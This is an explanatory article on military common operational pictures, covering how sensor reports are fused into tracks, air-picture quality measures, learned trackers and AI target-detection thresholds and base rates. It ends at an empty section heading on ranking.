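# Algorithmic decision support in military operations and the common operational picture

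## What a common operational picture is

A common operational picture is a display, usually a map on a screen, that several military headquarters use to see where forces are and what is happening around them. Commanders plan and give orders from it because they can rarely see the ground for themselves. Suppose the screen in a brigade headquarters shows a river, a road and a single bridge, with four blue rectangles west of the river and three red diamonds east of it. In the symbol standards that NATO and the US military use, a blue rectangle is a friendly unit and a red diamond is a hostile one. A yellow, clover-like shape would mark something that nobody has identified yet. Each diamond has an oval inside it, which stands for armour, and two short strokes on top, which stand for a battalion. The officer on watch can therefore see in a second or two that three enemy tank battalions face the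 bridge.

That reading leaves out a good deal. One diamond may rest on drone video from two minutes ago and another on a radio intercept from last night, yet the two look alike. The officer cannot see how sure the analyst was, or whether two of the diamonds are one battalion that two sensors reported separately. The standards allow for the time of the report beside a symbol and a dashed outline for a suspected position, but people often switch off the extra text on a crowded map. The empty ground north of the bridge looks the same whether a drone has searched it and found nothing or nobody has looked.

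### One display or many

Official definitions differ on what exactly is common. US joint doctrine, which applies to all the services when they operate together, defines the picture as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command" that helps commands to plan together and achieve situational awareness. This wording dates from at least 2003, when Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* quoted it as the official definition. US Army doctrine defines the picture as a display tailored to the user's requirements and based on data shared by more than one command. The military definition in IT Law Wiki's *Common Operational Picture* also limits the contents to one commander's area of interest, which by itself makes it hard for two commanders to see the same thing. Militerm's *COP*, an entry in Estonia's database of defence terms, gives both the identical and the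 tailored wording, and its Estonian text follows the tailored one.

This difference affects what two people can assume about each other's screens. Under the joint wording, a colonel and a general in different headquarters can discuss "the diamond by the bridge" knowing that both can see it. Under the Army wording, they share only the underlying data. The supply officer's screen shows fuel and roads and the air defender's shows aircraft, so neither has to search through information meant for the other. But neither can assume that the other has seen a given symbol, because a filter may have removed it. Somebody also has to choose the filters, and a unit can then be missing from a screen because of a setting, not only because no sensor found it.

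Defence officials have long been moving away from giving everyone an identical display. The 2003 report describes a "user-defined operational picture", which lets people pull the information they need instead of waiting for someone to send it. Guthrie, the official Nextgov quoted, wanted everybody to understand what is happening, which she distinguished from giving everybody the same view. She wanted people to look at different things and then combine what they saw. Besides being convenient, this could help catch errors, since a second view may show what the first one hides. Another official, Roby, made a similar complaint in Nextgov's *User-Oriented Netcentric Warfare* (2007), saying that users want to fit the information to their own experience and situation rather than have somebody dictate the picture to them.

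Even where the joint wording holds, the common operational picture contains smaller pictures. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2012) describes how each component of a joint task force (its land, air or naval part, for instance) provides its own tactical picture, which is a subset of both the task force's common tactical picture and the common operational picture. "Identical" therefore applies at most to the common operational picture as a whole. A looser definition that covers both practices is a display of relevant information about forces and events, drawn from common data and used by more than one command.

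### What the viewer understands

The joint definition ends with the aim of situational awareness. The standard account of that term comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex systems. Her 1995 paper, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, divides it into three levels: perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means given the person's goals, and projection of what will happen next.

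The officer with the bridge on the screen reaches the first level by noticing three red diamonds and where they are. The officer reaches the second by recognising that three tank battalions this close to the only crossing are probably gathering to use it, and the third by forecasting what they will do next, perhaps cross by dawn and cut the road behind the brigade. The display supplies nearly everything for the first level but much less for the other two, which depend on training, knowledge of how this enemy fights, and a sense of how long a river crossing takes. An officer can therefore read every symbol correctly and still mistake battalions gathering to cross for battalions stopping to rest.

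Endsley treats situational awareness as a person's state of knowledge, separate from the decision that follows. A commander may understand a situation well and still choose badly, or the reverse. This separation also lets researchers test awareness. In Endsley's method, they stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens, and ask the operators what was where, what it meant and what was about to happen. They then compare the answers with what was true in the simulation.

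Military usage is less careful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operating Policy* (2024) calls the Global Command and Control System-Joint, the software behind the US military's worldwide picture, the Defense Department's "system of record for situational awareness". On Endsley's account, software can hold the display, but situational awareness exists only in the person looking at it. The two are easy to confuse, and people who confuse them will assume that every improvement to the display improves understanding.

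Shared situational awareness is the overlap in what several people or headquarters understand about a situation. The overlap matters only for information that more than one of them needs. A supply officer and an air defender both need to know whether a bridge still stands, while the brigade's fuel state concerns mainly the supply officer. A shared understanding can also be wrong, as when both officers believe the bridge still stands an hour after it fell.

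### From the plotting table to the network

In 1940 the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command followed German raids on a large table map. Radar stations and ground observers telephoned in their reports, officers reconciled conflicting reports, and plotters moved counters across the table. Everyone in the room looked at the same table, so they shared an identical display. Other operations rooms had their own tables, which staff kept consistent by telephone.

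Computers first took over part of this work in air defence. From 1958, the American SAGE system (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) sent radar data over telephone lines to large computers, which drew the aircraft on operators' screens. By the 1980s, such software could also act on what it displayed. The US air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis contained expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

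On land, the large change was friendly-force tracking. By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many US vehicles carried a satellite-navigation receiver and a transmitter that reported the vehicle's position, so blue symbols moved on the map without anyone plotting them. The picture improved unevenly because friendly units report their own positions, while enemy units try to avoid detection. A blue rectangle is therefore usually based on better evidence than a red diamond, though the screen draws both with the same solid line. The automated display also still depended on people to supply information. In January 2003, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2003) set out who had to report what in order to start and maintain the joint picture.

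A theory of war had meanwhile developed around the shared display. David Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein set it out in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999). They argued that connecting the people who sense, decide and shoot would lead them to share information, and that this would give them shared awareness. Units could then coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders from above, so the force would act faster and fight better. The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) had made a similar argument in a 1990s concept paper, expecting a common view of the battlefield to free individual soldiers to act independently. By 2007, according to Nextgov, the single identical display was a longstanding goal of the network-centric programme.

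The first link in the chain is mostly an engineering problem, and engineers have largely solved it. The second is a claim about people, and on Endsley's model it can fail when everyone perceives the same symbols but comprehends them differently. The last link requires good decisions as well as good awareness. Alberts and his co-authors relied partly on business examples such as Wal-Mart, where shared sales data let suppliers restock shelves without waiting for instructions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a till records each sale more or less correctly and customers, unlike an enemy, aren't trying to mislead the store.

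Some of the engineering has also proved harder than the theory suggested. *Why Intelligence Agencies Think They Can Finally Build a Common Picture*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the third attempt in ten years to build a "common intelligence picture", a single stream of data for commanders and their subordinates. The first two attempts failed. Greg Ryckman, a senior official at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, expected the third to succeed because the technology was better, there was a new urgency, and cultural barriers had eroded "to an extent", so the earlier problems were evidently not only technical.

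### Software that compiles and interprets

A decision-support system is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information, or proposes actions, for a human who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Machine learning has since replaced much of that hand-written logic with models trained on data. According to the paper, the main military contribution of these systems is to analyse raw intelligence and combine disparate sources into a coherent operational picture, after which the software can generate and rank possible courses of action.

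Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no single clear definition of an AI-enabled decision-support system in the literature and proposed their own. Under their definition, such a system performs all six of the functions below.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and links them in one continuously updated knowledge base | Sensor reports, imagery, unit positions, weather, orders, social media posts |
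| Generate | Draws out information that suits one user's role | For an air defender, airborne objects that might be threats and the units able to intercept them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own dashboards, reports and workflows | A watch officer rearranges a display for one task |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | After a human approves, the software sends target data and fire orders to artillery units |
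| Share | Passes all or part of the knowledge base to other authorised users | The software redacts a report to fit the recipient's clearance |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | The software reads the status of artillery units from the Army's fire-control system, so that nobody retypes it |

Requiring all six functions is strict, but Wood and colleagues also count much narrower tools, such as the facial-recognition service that Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine. So the six functions are best read as a description of a full platform.

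Two of them bear on the dispute over definitions. "Enable" gives each user a different screen, and "share" filters, redacts and summarises information according to who is receiving it. A headquarters that works through such a platform has the tailored kind of picture, whatever its doctrine prescribes. "Generate" departs further from the plotting table, which showed positions and left viewers to interpret them. In CSET's example, software for a senior commander highlights unusual enemy behaviour, assesses the risk and suggests a response. This is work at Endsley's second and third levels, so the software has done part of the interpretation before the commander sees the picture.

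Palantir's Maven Smart System is the platform that has spread furthest in the US military. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) writes that it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts, and that officials say it handles about six million pages of text a day. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, but the test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting work, where CSET credits it with letting 20 people do what had taken 2,000 in 2003. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had 20,000 active users. By early 2026 every combatant command (a top-level US headquarters responsible for a region or a function such as transport) held licences.

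Until this autumn, only certain Marine Corps commands could use Maven, and only on the military's secret-level network. Terrill reports that an agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to every command, including reserves, on any network that a Marine has permission to use. Some 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before a training summit in August. The Corps has also replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, so units now file reports on the same platform where their superiors read them. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, by the Pentagon AI chief's count, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. This saves labour, but it may also leave officers with fewer separate places to check a doubtful symbol.

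NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought its own version of Maven, MSS NATO, for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Ukraine built its own system, Delta, which puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a digital map that soldiers can open on an ordinary laptop or tablet. The Ukrainian government formally approved Delta for the defence forces in February 2023. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta with Maven as software that gathers and sorts intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, but warn that such systems differ substantially. Licences, accounts and approvals measure access to these systems, not how well their users understand a battle.

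### Three gaps

A commander's understanding can go wrong in three places between the ground and the order.

The first gap is between the world and the picture. The diamond may be in the wrong place or stand for a unit that has left, or a battalion may be in the woods with no symbol to show it. To keep the picture running, US Joint Chiefs of Staff policy requires the most important sites of the global system to be available 99.8 per cent of the time, which allows about seventeen and a half hours of unscheduled outage a year. The policy sensibly counts lost tracks as outages (a track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity), along with delays and sensor failures that damage the picture's accuracy. But it does not count a mistaken report that arrives promptly, so a site could meet the standard all year while its picture showed a battalion in the wrong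 valley.

The second gap is between the picture and the viewer's understanding of it. Even when the display is perfect, an officer can miss a symbol, read too much into it, or predict the wrong next move. Decision-support software changes this gap because the viewer now reads conclusions as well as positions, and has to judge how far to rely on those conclusions. People may rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject output that is better than their own judgement.

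The third gap separates one viewer's understanding from another's. The word "common" seems to rule this gap out, but the joint definition closes only part of it. An identical display removes the differences that come from different screens, but not those that come from different training, orders and worries. Suppose that the brigade commander looks at the three diamonds and expects a crossing, while the division commander, forty kilometres back, takes them for a feint. A telephone call would reveal the difference, but having the same screen gives them less reason to make one. Even if every viewer understood the display in the same way, the first gap would remain as wide as before if the picture were false.

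## How sensor reports are merged into tracks on one map

Each red diamond on the commander's map stands for a track, the system's running estimate of one object. Software makes tracks by combining reports from several sources into one estimate, a process called data fusion. The software detects an object, aligns the reports in time and place, assigns each report to a track, estimates a position, attaches an identity and draws a symbol. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake usually reaches the screen as a diamond that looks like any other.

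### Detection and alignment

Detection turns a raw signal into a report. A radar, for example, receives a continuous stream of echoes, and its software reports an object wherever an echo exceeds some threshold. The report contains a time, a position and usually an estimate of the position's error. Lowering the threshold helps the radar detect faint aircraft but also makes it report more waves and birds as objects. Some false objects closely resemble real ones. *The Single Integrated Air Picture* (Masinsin, 2000), a paper by a US Marine Corps major, describes pockets of turbulent air that seem to drift at about 60 knots and return an echo like a small aircraft's.

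Each sensor reports positions in its own coordinates. A radar gives a distance and a bearing, while a drone camera gives a spot in a video frame. Alignment converts these reports to one grid and one clock, which requires knowing where each sensor was, which way it pointed and when it made each report. According to Masinsin, failure to align sensors with north was the most basic reason why one aircraft appeared as two. An error of three milliradians, about a sixth of a degree, displaces an aircraft by 900 metres at a range of 300 kilometres. Masinsin describes displacements of tens of kilometres, which would require a much larger error. Every report from a misaligned radar is off in the same direction, so averaging more of them doesn't correct the error.

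Timing errors cause similar problems. Suppose sensor A puts a vehicle 100 m past a road junction, with a standard deviation of 30 m, meaning that about two-thirds of its errors are smaller than 30 m. Sensor B puts a vehicle at 160 m, with a standard deviation of 60 m. If B measured four seconds after A and the vehicle was moving away from the junction at 54 km/h, it travelled 60 m between the measurements, which explains the whole difference. The rest of the example assumes that both reports refer to the same instant.

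### Deciding which reports belong together

Association takes the aligned reports and the existing tracks and pairs them up. Reports that fit no track can start new ones. The usual test divides the squared distance between two positions by the sum of their variances (a variance is a squared standard deviation):

$$d^2 = \frac{(160-100)^2}{30^2+60^2} = \frac{3{,}600}{4{,}500} = 0.8$$

If both sensors detected the same vehicle, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, $d^2$ will be below 3.84 in 95 per cent of cases. Engineers call this limit a gate. The result of 0.8 is well below it, so the software can treat the two reports as one vehicle. The reports could differ by 131 m and still pass.

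Reports that pass the gate are compatible, but they could still come from different vehicles. Two trucks driving 60 m apart would give exactly the same numbers. The gate also separates some reports that belong together. At 95 per cent, the software wrongly splits about 50 of every 1,000 true pairs, and each split can put an extra vehicle on the map.

Crowded scenes are harder because one report may fall inside several gates. The simplest rule assigns the report to the nearest track. Joint probabilistic data association averages over the possible pairings, weighting each by its probability. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several complete sets of pairings until later reports make one more likely than the others, which takes more computing. Objects often crowd together or manoeuvre in combat, and *NavEYE* (2026), a paper on tracking ships, reports that such methods get markedly worse when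 objects do either. It also reports that the methods are sensitive to engineers' assumptions about sensor noise and motion.

### Estimating the position

Once the software has paired the reports, it averages them, giving each a weight of one over its variance. B's standard deviation is twice A's, so A's report gets four times the weight:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{100/30^2 + 160/60^2}{1/30^2 + 1/60^2} = 112\text{ m}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/30^2+1/60^2}} \approx 27\text{ m}$$

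The track is at 112 m with a standard deviation of about 27 m, slightly more precise than A alone. A Kalman filter repeats this calculation for a moving vehicle. It predicts where the vehicle should be at the time of the next report, widens the uncertainty to allow for error in the prediction, and averages the prediction with the report.

The formula for $\sigma$ doesn't use the two reported positions, so the software would give an error of 27 m whether B had reported 100 m or 230 m. Only the gate depends on how far apart the two reports are. If there were really two trucks, at 100 m and 160 m, the software would produce one track at 112 m with a smaller error than either sensor reported, and one truck would be missing from the map.

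The formula also requires that the errors in the two reports be independent, and military networks often break this condition.

### Counting one report twice

Suppose A's report also goes to a neighbouring headquarters, which adds it to its own picture and sends out a track. The track comes back under a new number, with nothing to show that it came from A, so the software treats it as a new observation. Two independent reports with a standard deviation of 30 m would give a combined standard deviation of $30/\sqrt{2}$, or about 21 m. The software therefore gives 21 m as the error for A's position, although nobody has measured anything new. After nine copies, the stated error would be 10 m. If B's report is also included, the extra copy of A moves the track from 112 m to 107 m and cuts the stated error from 27 m to 20 m.

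Engineers call this data incest, or double counting, according to the review *Radar networks* (2020). Any loop in a network can cause it, according to *Distributed multi-object tracking over sensor networks* (2015), a dissertation on sensors that work without a central hub. It can also happen without an exact copy. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists other reasons why two tracks may share errors: the systems began from the same prior information, observed overlapping scenes, or used the same model of how targets move. In general, treating related estimates as independent makes the combined estimate overconfident, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. People make a similar mistake with written intelligence when they take a repeated report as confirmation.

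The false precision then affects the next association. Suppose a third sensor, C, with a standard deviation of 20 m, reports the vehicle at 170 m. Against A's correct estimate, $d^2$ is 4,900/1,300, or about 3.8, which is just inside the gate. Against the double-counted estimate, it is 4,900/850, or about 5.8, which is outside. The software therefore rejects C's report and may start another track, which would make the one vehicle appear as two on the map.

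A system can sometimes avoid counting a report twice by keeping its provenance, the record of where it came from, when, and what was done to it, and subtracting any repeats. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015), which treats the same problem among people who pass on opinions, gives an example in which two agents exchange estimates over several rounds. An estimate from the first round reaches a later point by several paths, and subtracting the surplus copies cancels the error completely. The paper also gives a network in which exact removal is impossible because the later point never receives what it would need to subtract. A headquarters that gets only finished tracks from its neighbours may well be in that position.

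### Covariance intersection

In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a way to combine two estimates without knowing how much they share. Their method, covariance intersection, works with covariances, which extend the variance to several dimensions and which engineers usually draw as an ellipse around the estimated position. With estimates $\hat{x}_A$ and $\hat{x}_B$ and covariances $P_A$ and $P_B$, it computes

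$$P^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x} = P\left[\omega P_A^{-1}\hat{x}_A + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}\hat{x}_B\right]$$

where $\omega$ is a number from 0 to 1, which the software usually chooses to make the resulting ellipse as small as possible. Ordinary fusion gives both estimates full weight. Here the weights sum to one, so two copies of a report count as one report. If A's report comes back through the neighbouring headquarters, the result stays at 100 m with a standard deviation of 30 m for any value of $\omega$.

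The stated error covariance is then an upper bound on the true one, according to *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016). But this guarantee holds only if the input error estimates are not too small. A radar with an undetected misalignment will understate its error before the method is applied.

This safeguard reduces precision when the reports really are independent. With equal weights, A and B give 112 m with a standard deviation of 38 m, which is worse than A alone. The best choice is $\omega = 1$, which discards B's report. For positions along a single line, the method can never do better than keeping the more precise report. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this loss of precision to the method treating all its sources as totally correlated, which prevents it from using any independent information they contain.

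Covariance intersection does better in two dimensions. Suppose one radar is accurate to 10 m from east to west but only 50 m from north to south, and another radar is the reverse. Fusing their reports as if they were independent gives an accuracy of about 10 m in both directions, while covariance intersection gives about 14 m. The wider ellipse is deliberate, as *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) emphasises, and it is still far more useful than either radar's own. The game-theoretic paper proposes a less cautious rule that also allows for unknown correlation, and reports better results than covariance intersection in simulation. For a military network with unknown loops, some loss of precision seems acceptable, particularly since an overconfident track can cause the mistaken split that followed C's report.

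### Identity and display

Identification gives a track a label such as friend, hostile or unknown, based on whatever evidence is available, such as a transponder reply, a radar signature, a flight route or a pilot's sighting. The system stores the label under the track's number, so losing the number usually means losing the label. Masinsin explains that if a radar loses an aircraft behind a hill for long enough, the system drops the track along with its identity, altitude and group size. Operators have to identify the aircraft again when it reappears.

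A label can also change when a track is sent to another unit. According to Masinsin, Link 16, a military network for exchanging tracks, had eight identity categories, while the older Link 11 had about half as many and none for "suspect". An aircraft labelled suspect on Link 16 could therefore appear as hostile or unknown on Link 11, or not appear at all.

In the last step, the software applies the user's filters to the stored tracks and draws a symbol for each one that remains, so the estimate of 112 m, give or take 27 m, becomes a diamond at a single point. Storage limits can also keep tracks off the display. The Marine Corps air-defence centre that Masinsin describes could hold 250 tracks and discarded any beyond that without showing them to the operator. Exercises off Virginia exceeded that limit when the nearby civil airport and naval air station were busy.

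### Duplicates, swaps and late reports

A duplicate track makes one aircraft look like two. It can start with a misaligned radar, a report just outside the gate or an estimate whose stated error is too small. During ASCIET 99, a US exercise that tested how well the services passed identification data to one another, operators and observers noticed many duplicates. The official scores are classified, so Masinsin published his own traffic-light ratings. He rated both the clarity of the picture and the continuity of identities red.

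The problem persisted in newer equipment. The Cooperative Engagement Capability is a US Navy network that fuses data from a unit's own sensors with data from other ships and aircraft. When the Navy tested it on the E-2D radar aircraft in 2012 and 2013, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) found duplicates "well in excess of historical results". DOT&E later reported preliminary signs that the Navy had corrected some earlier deficiencies. But it judged a 2019 follow-on test inadequate because the Navy had not followed the approved plan, so it's hard to say how far the network has improved. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the Air Force's E-3 AWACS radar aircraft also had difficulty consistently combining its own and outside data into a single track in tests in fiscal year 2016.

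Swapped identities are harder to notice because the number of symbols stays correct. When a friendly and a hostile aircraft cross, the next report from each may fall inside both gates. If the software assigns each report to the wrong track, the friendly label continues along the hostile aircraft's path. DOT&E (2012) found that the E-2D had better surveillance capabilities than its predecessor but swapped labels between crossing or closely spaced aircraft. Crews had to correct the labels by hand in crowded airspace, when they had the least time to do it. Changed track numbers can cause similar confusion, as they did aboard the USS Vincennes before it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

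In a sensor network, two sensors that detect different new objects at the same moment may give them the same label. *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) prevents this by adding to each label the identity of the sensor that first detected the object. A single object can also collect several labels over time. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), which simulated drone tracking with mobile-phone signals, the tracker needed several labels to cover one drone's flight. The paper scores the fragments together because they all lie on the drone's true path. Its accuracy figures therefore don't reflect the breaks, where an operator following one label would have lost the drone.

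Delay can produce any of these errors. An airliner covers about a kilometre in four seconds. If a report arrives four seconds late with a correct timestamp, the software can move the position forward and widen the uncertainty. Without a correct timestamp, the report may fall outside the gate, and the software may create a second track a kilometre behind the first.

### Measuring the air picture

An air picture is easier to test than a ground picture because an exercise can record where every participating aircraft was. The US armed services wanted a "single integrated air picture" (SIAP), in which all units hold the same unambiguous track for each airborne object. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight measures of how close they were to that goal.

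| Measure | What analysts calculate | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of real objects that have at least one track | 100% |
| Clarity | Tracks per tracked object, and the share of tracks that match no object | 1 and 0% |
| Continuity | How often an object's track number changes, and the longest unbroken track as a share of flight time | 0 and 100% |
| Kinematic accuracy | Typical (root-mean-square) error in position and in velocity | 0 |
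| Identification completeness | Share of tracked objects with some identification | 100% |
| Identification correctness, or accuracy | Share of tracked objects with the right identification and no wrong one | 100% |
| Identification clarity | Share of tracked objects with both a right and a wrong identification | 0% |
| Commonality | Tracks that all units hold with the same number, position and identity, as a share of tracks that any unit holds | 100% |

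If ten aircraft are in the air and a headquarters has twelve tracks, eleven of them on nine of the aircraft and one on nothing, completeness is 90 per cent, there are 1.2 tracks per tracked aircraft, and 8 per cent of the tracks are spurious. An officer counting symbols would count twelve aircraft. If six of the nine tracked aircraft have the right identity, one has a wrong one, one has both a right and a wrong one, and one has none, identification completeness is 89 per cent because it counts any label, right or wrong, but correctness is only 67 per cent.

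Commonality is also a poor measure of accuracy. In Masinsin's example of a picture that was not common, one system showed track 1057 as hostile and an AWACS showed it as unknown. If the AWACS had copied the hostile label, commonality would have improved even if the aircraft was an airliner.

The task force did not measure timeliness separately. It reasoned that completeness, clarity and accuracy already depend on timely data, and it expected delay to have only second-order effects on the scores. It proposed to study delay through measures of individual systems and missions instead. This is reasonable for comparing engineering changes, but a commander can't tell from a high average whether the one track that mattered arrived in time. Completeness also counts every object equally, so a picture that shows 99 airliners and misses a cruise missile scores as 99 per cent complete.

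No measure in the set compares a track's stated error with its actual error. When A's report comes back as a second observation, the track stays at 100 m and kinematic accuracy doesn't change, but the stated error is now 21 m when it should be 30 m. Double counting can therefore go unnoticed until it causes a duplicate or pulls a track out of place.

Analysts also take the measurements from each system's stored tracks, before display filters apply, so the scores don't cover what an operator saw or understood. The analysts also need a record of where the aircraft really were. For exercises without one, the task force suggests comparing units' pictures or checking one unit's picture for consistency over time. In a war these may be the only checks available, and comparing units can't reveal an error that they all received from the same source.

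### Learned trackers

Recent work replaces some hand-written rules with models trained on data. *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (Liu and Dai, 2026) gives the most detailed results for association. Its network learns to score each pairing of a report with a track, but keeps a Kalman-style update for position and a probability that each object still exists. The paper compares it with classical trackers and an earlier neural tracker, Track-MT3, in three simulated settings of increasing difficulty. The main score, GOSPA, adds up position errors, missed objects and false objects, and lower is better.

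| Tracker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMBM (classical, the best on average) | 0.270 | 0.982 | 1.945 | 1.066 |
| Track-MT3 | 0.609 | 0.990 | 1.680 | 1.093 |
| Liu and Dai's tracker | 0.166 | 0.828 | 1.652 | 0.882 |

The new tracker's mean error is about 19 per cent lower than Track-MT3's and 17 per cent lower than PMBM's. It takes 31 milliseconds a frame, compared with 81 for PMBM. Liu and Dai gave the classical trackers the true noise and clutter settings of each simulation, an advantage those trackers would not have in the field. But they trained the network on the same three kinds of scene they used to test it, so the results don't show how well it would work with an unfamiliar radar or an enemy who flies differently.

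The new tracker's advantage also shrinks in the hard setting, where help is most needed. That setting has up to 16 objects, 15 per cent of detections missing and about 15 false reports a frame, and the tracker is less than 2 per cent better than Track-MT3. It locates objects more accurately but misses slightly more of them and reports slightly more false ones. Much of its success depends on an old rule that one report should belong to one object. When Liu and Dai removed the mechanism that enforces this rule, the penalty for false objects in the hard setting rose from 0.25 to 1.33.

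Other studies improve narrower parts of the pipeline. Westerkam and Pedersen (2026), in *Joint Data Association and Tracking for Surveillance Radar Using Gaussian Processes*, estimate the pairings and the path together for a drone seen by radar. Their method did better than a Kalman filter and a more modern method over a wide range of detection rates, but it tracks only one target at a time. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025), which the Australian defence department funded, uses a neural network to detect objects among echoes from the sea. This method did better than existing ones in every scenario tested, but the paper leaves closely spaced targets and computing time for later work.

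Learned matching still needs sensor reports to be aligned. *Multi-Modal Graph Neural Network-Inspired Vessel Identification and Tracking for UAV-Based Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reports that rule-based matching of drone video with the positions that ships broadcast depends heavily on accurate coordinates and clocks, and warns that learned matching has to be judged together with both. Learning also doesn't settle what to do when the evidence fits two objects for a long time, which Liu and Dai name as their tracker's main limitation. Their tracker widens the stated uncertainty when the candidate positions disagree, unlike the simple weighted average of A and B, but it keeps a single position for the track where multiple hypothesis tracking could keep two.

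## How algorithms pick out and rank possible targets

A radar reports an object when its echo is strong enough. A photograph needs more interpretation, because a missile launcher and a timber lorry may be equally bright and about the same length. Software called a detector finds possible objects in images and gives each one a score. People set the minimum score an object needs to appear on a screen. An object that appears may then become a target nomination, which is a proposal to consider attacking it.

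### From pixels to boxes

To a computer, an aerial photograph is a grid of numbers. A detector multiplies small patches of the grid by stored weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to combinations such as a row of wheels under a long tube. For many positions in the image, the last layer gives the corners of a box and a number $z$ for each type of object on a fixed list. A common formula turns $z$ into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

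$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $z$ for "launcher" is 2.2, the score is 0.90.

The software often draws several boxes around the same object. It compares two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a limit, often about half, it keeps only the box with the higher score. This removes duplicates, but it can also remove the box around one of two launchers parked close together.

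The weights come from training. People draw boxes on example images and label the contents, and a training program adjusts the weights until the detector's output is close to the labels. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that one algorithm needs about 10,000 labelled images. Of more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22, only about two dozen were kept for use in Ukraine.

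According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven's map outlines possible targets in yellow, and outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers had one proposal to check, but a detector that covers a whole region produces far more, and most of them can be wrong even if the detector is good.

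### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. The base rate, meaning the share of examined objects that are what the system is looking for, is 1 per cent. The detector flags 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else, which gives 90 true alerts and 198 false ones. It has classified 97.9 per cent of the objects correctly, but only about 31 per cent of its alerts are right.

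In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of launchers flagged and $f$ the share of other objects flagged, then

$$P(\text{launcher} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If the same detector moves to a quieter region with 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, it will produce 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alerts will be right.

Intercepted conversations cause the same difficulty. The Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), also published in the NZ Herald, reports that Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb. Israeli software couldn't tell when the word was being used as code. Since most people who use the word mean the fruit, analysts received a flood of useless alerts.

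As with a radar, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also misses more real objects. The table's middle row is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other objects flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 3 | 792 | 11% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70% |

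Moving from the middle setting to the high one removes 168 false alerts but misses another 20 launchers. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes 74 hours at the low setting, 24 at the middle one and a little over 8 at the high one.

The best setting depends on what follows an alert. If $c$ is the harm from acting on a false alert and $m$ is the harm from ignoring a real launcher, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a launcher exceeds $c/(c+m)$. If missing a launcher is 50 times as bad as wasting a drone flight on a second look, any probability above 2 per cent justifies the flight. If striking the wrong object is nine times as bad as missing a launcher, the probability should exceed 90 per cent, which none of the three settings reaches.

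A second source can help filter out false alerts. If an independent sensor with the same error rates checked all 288 alerts, it would confirm 81 of the launchers and only about 4 of the other objects, so 95 per cent of the confirmed alerts would be right. Checking the same photograph again helps less because the two checks aren't independent, and a timber lorry that looked like a launcher the first time will probably look like one again.

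### Ranking

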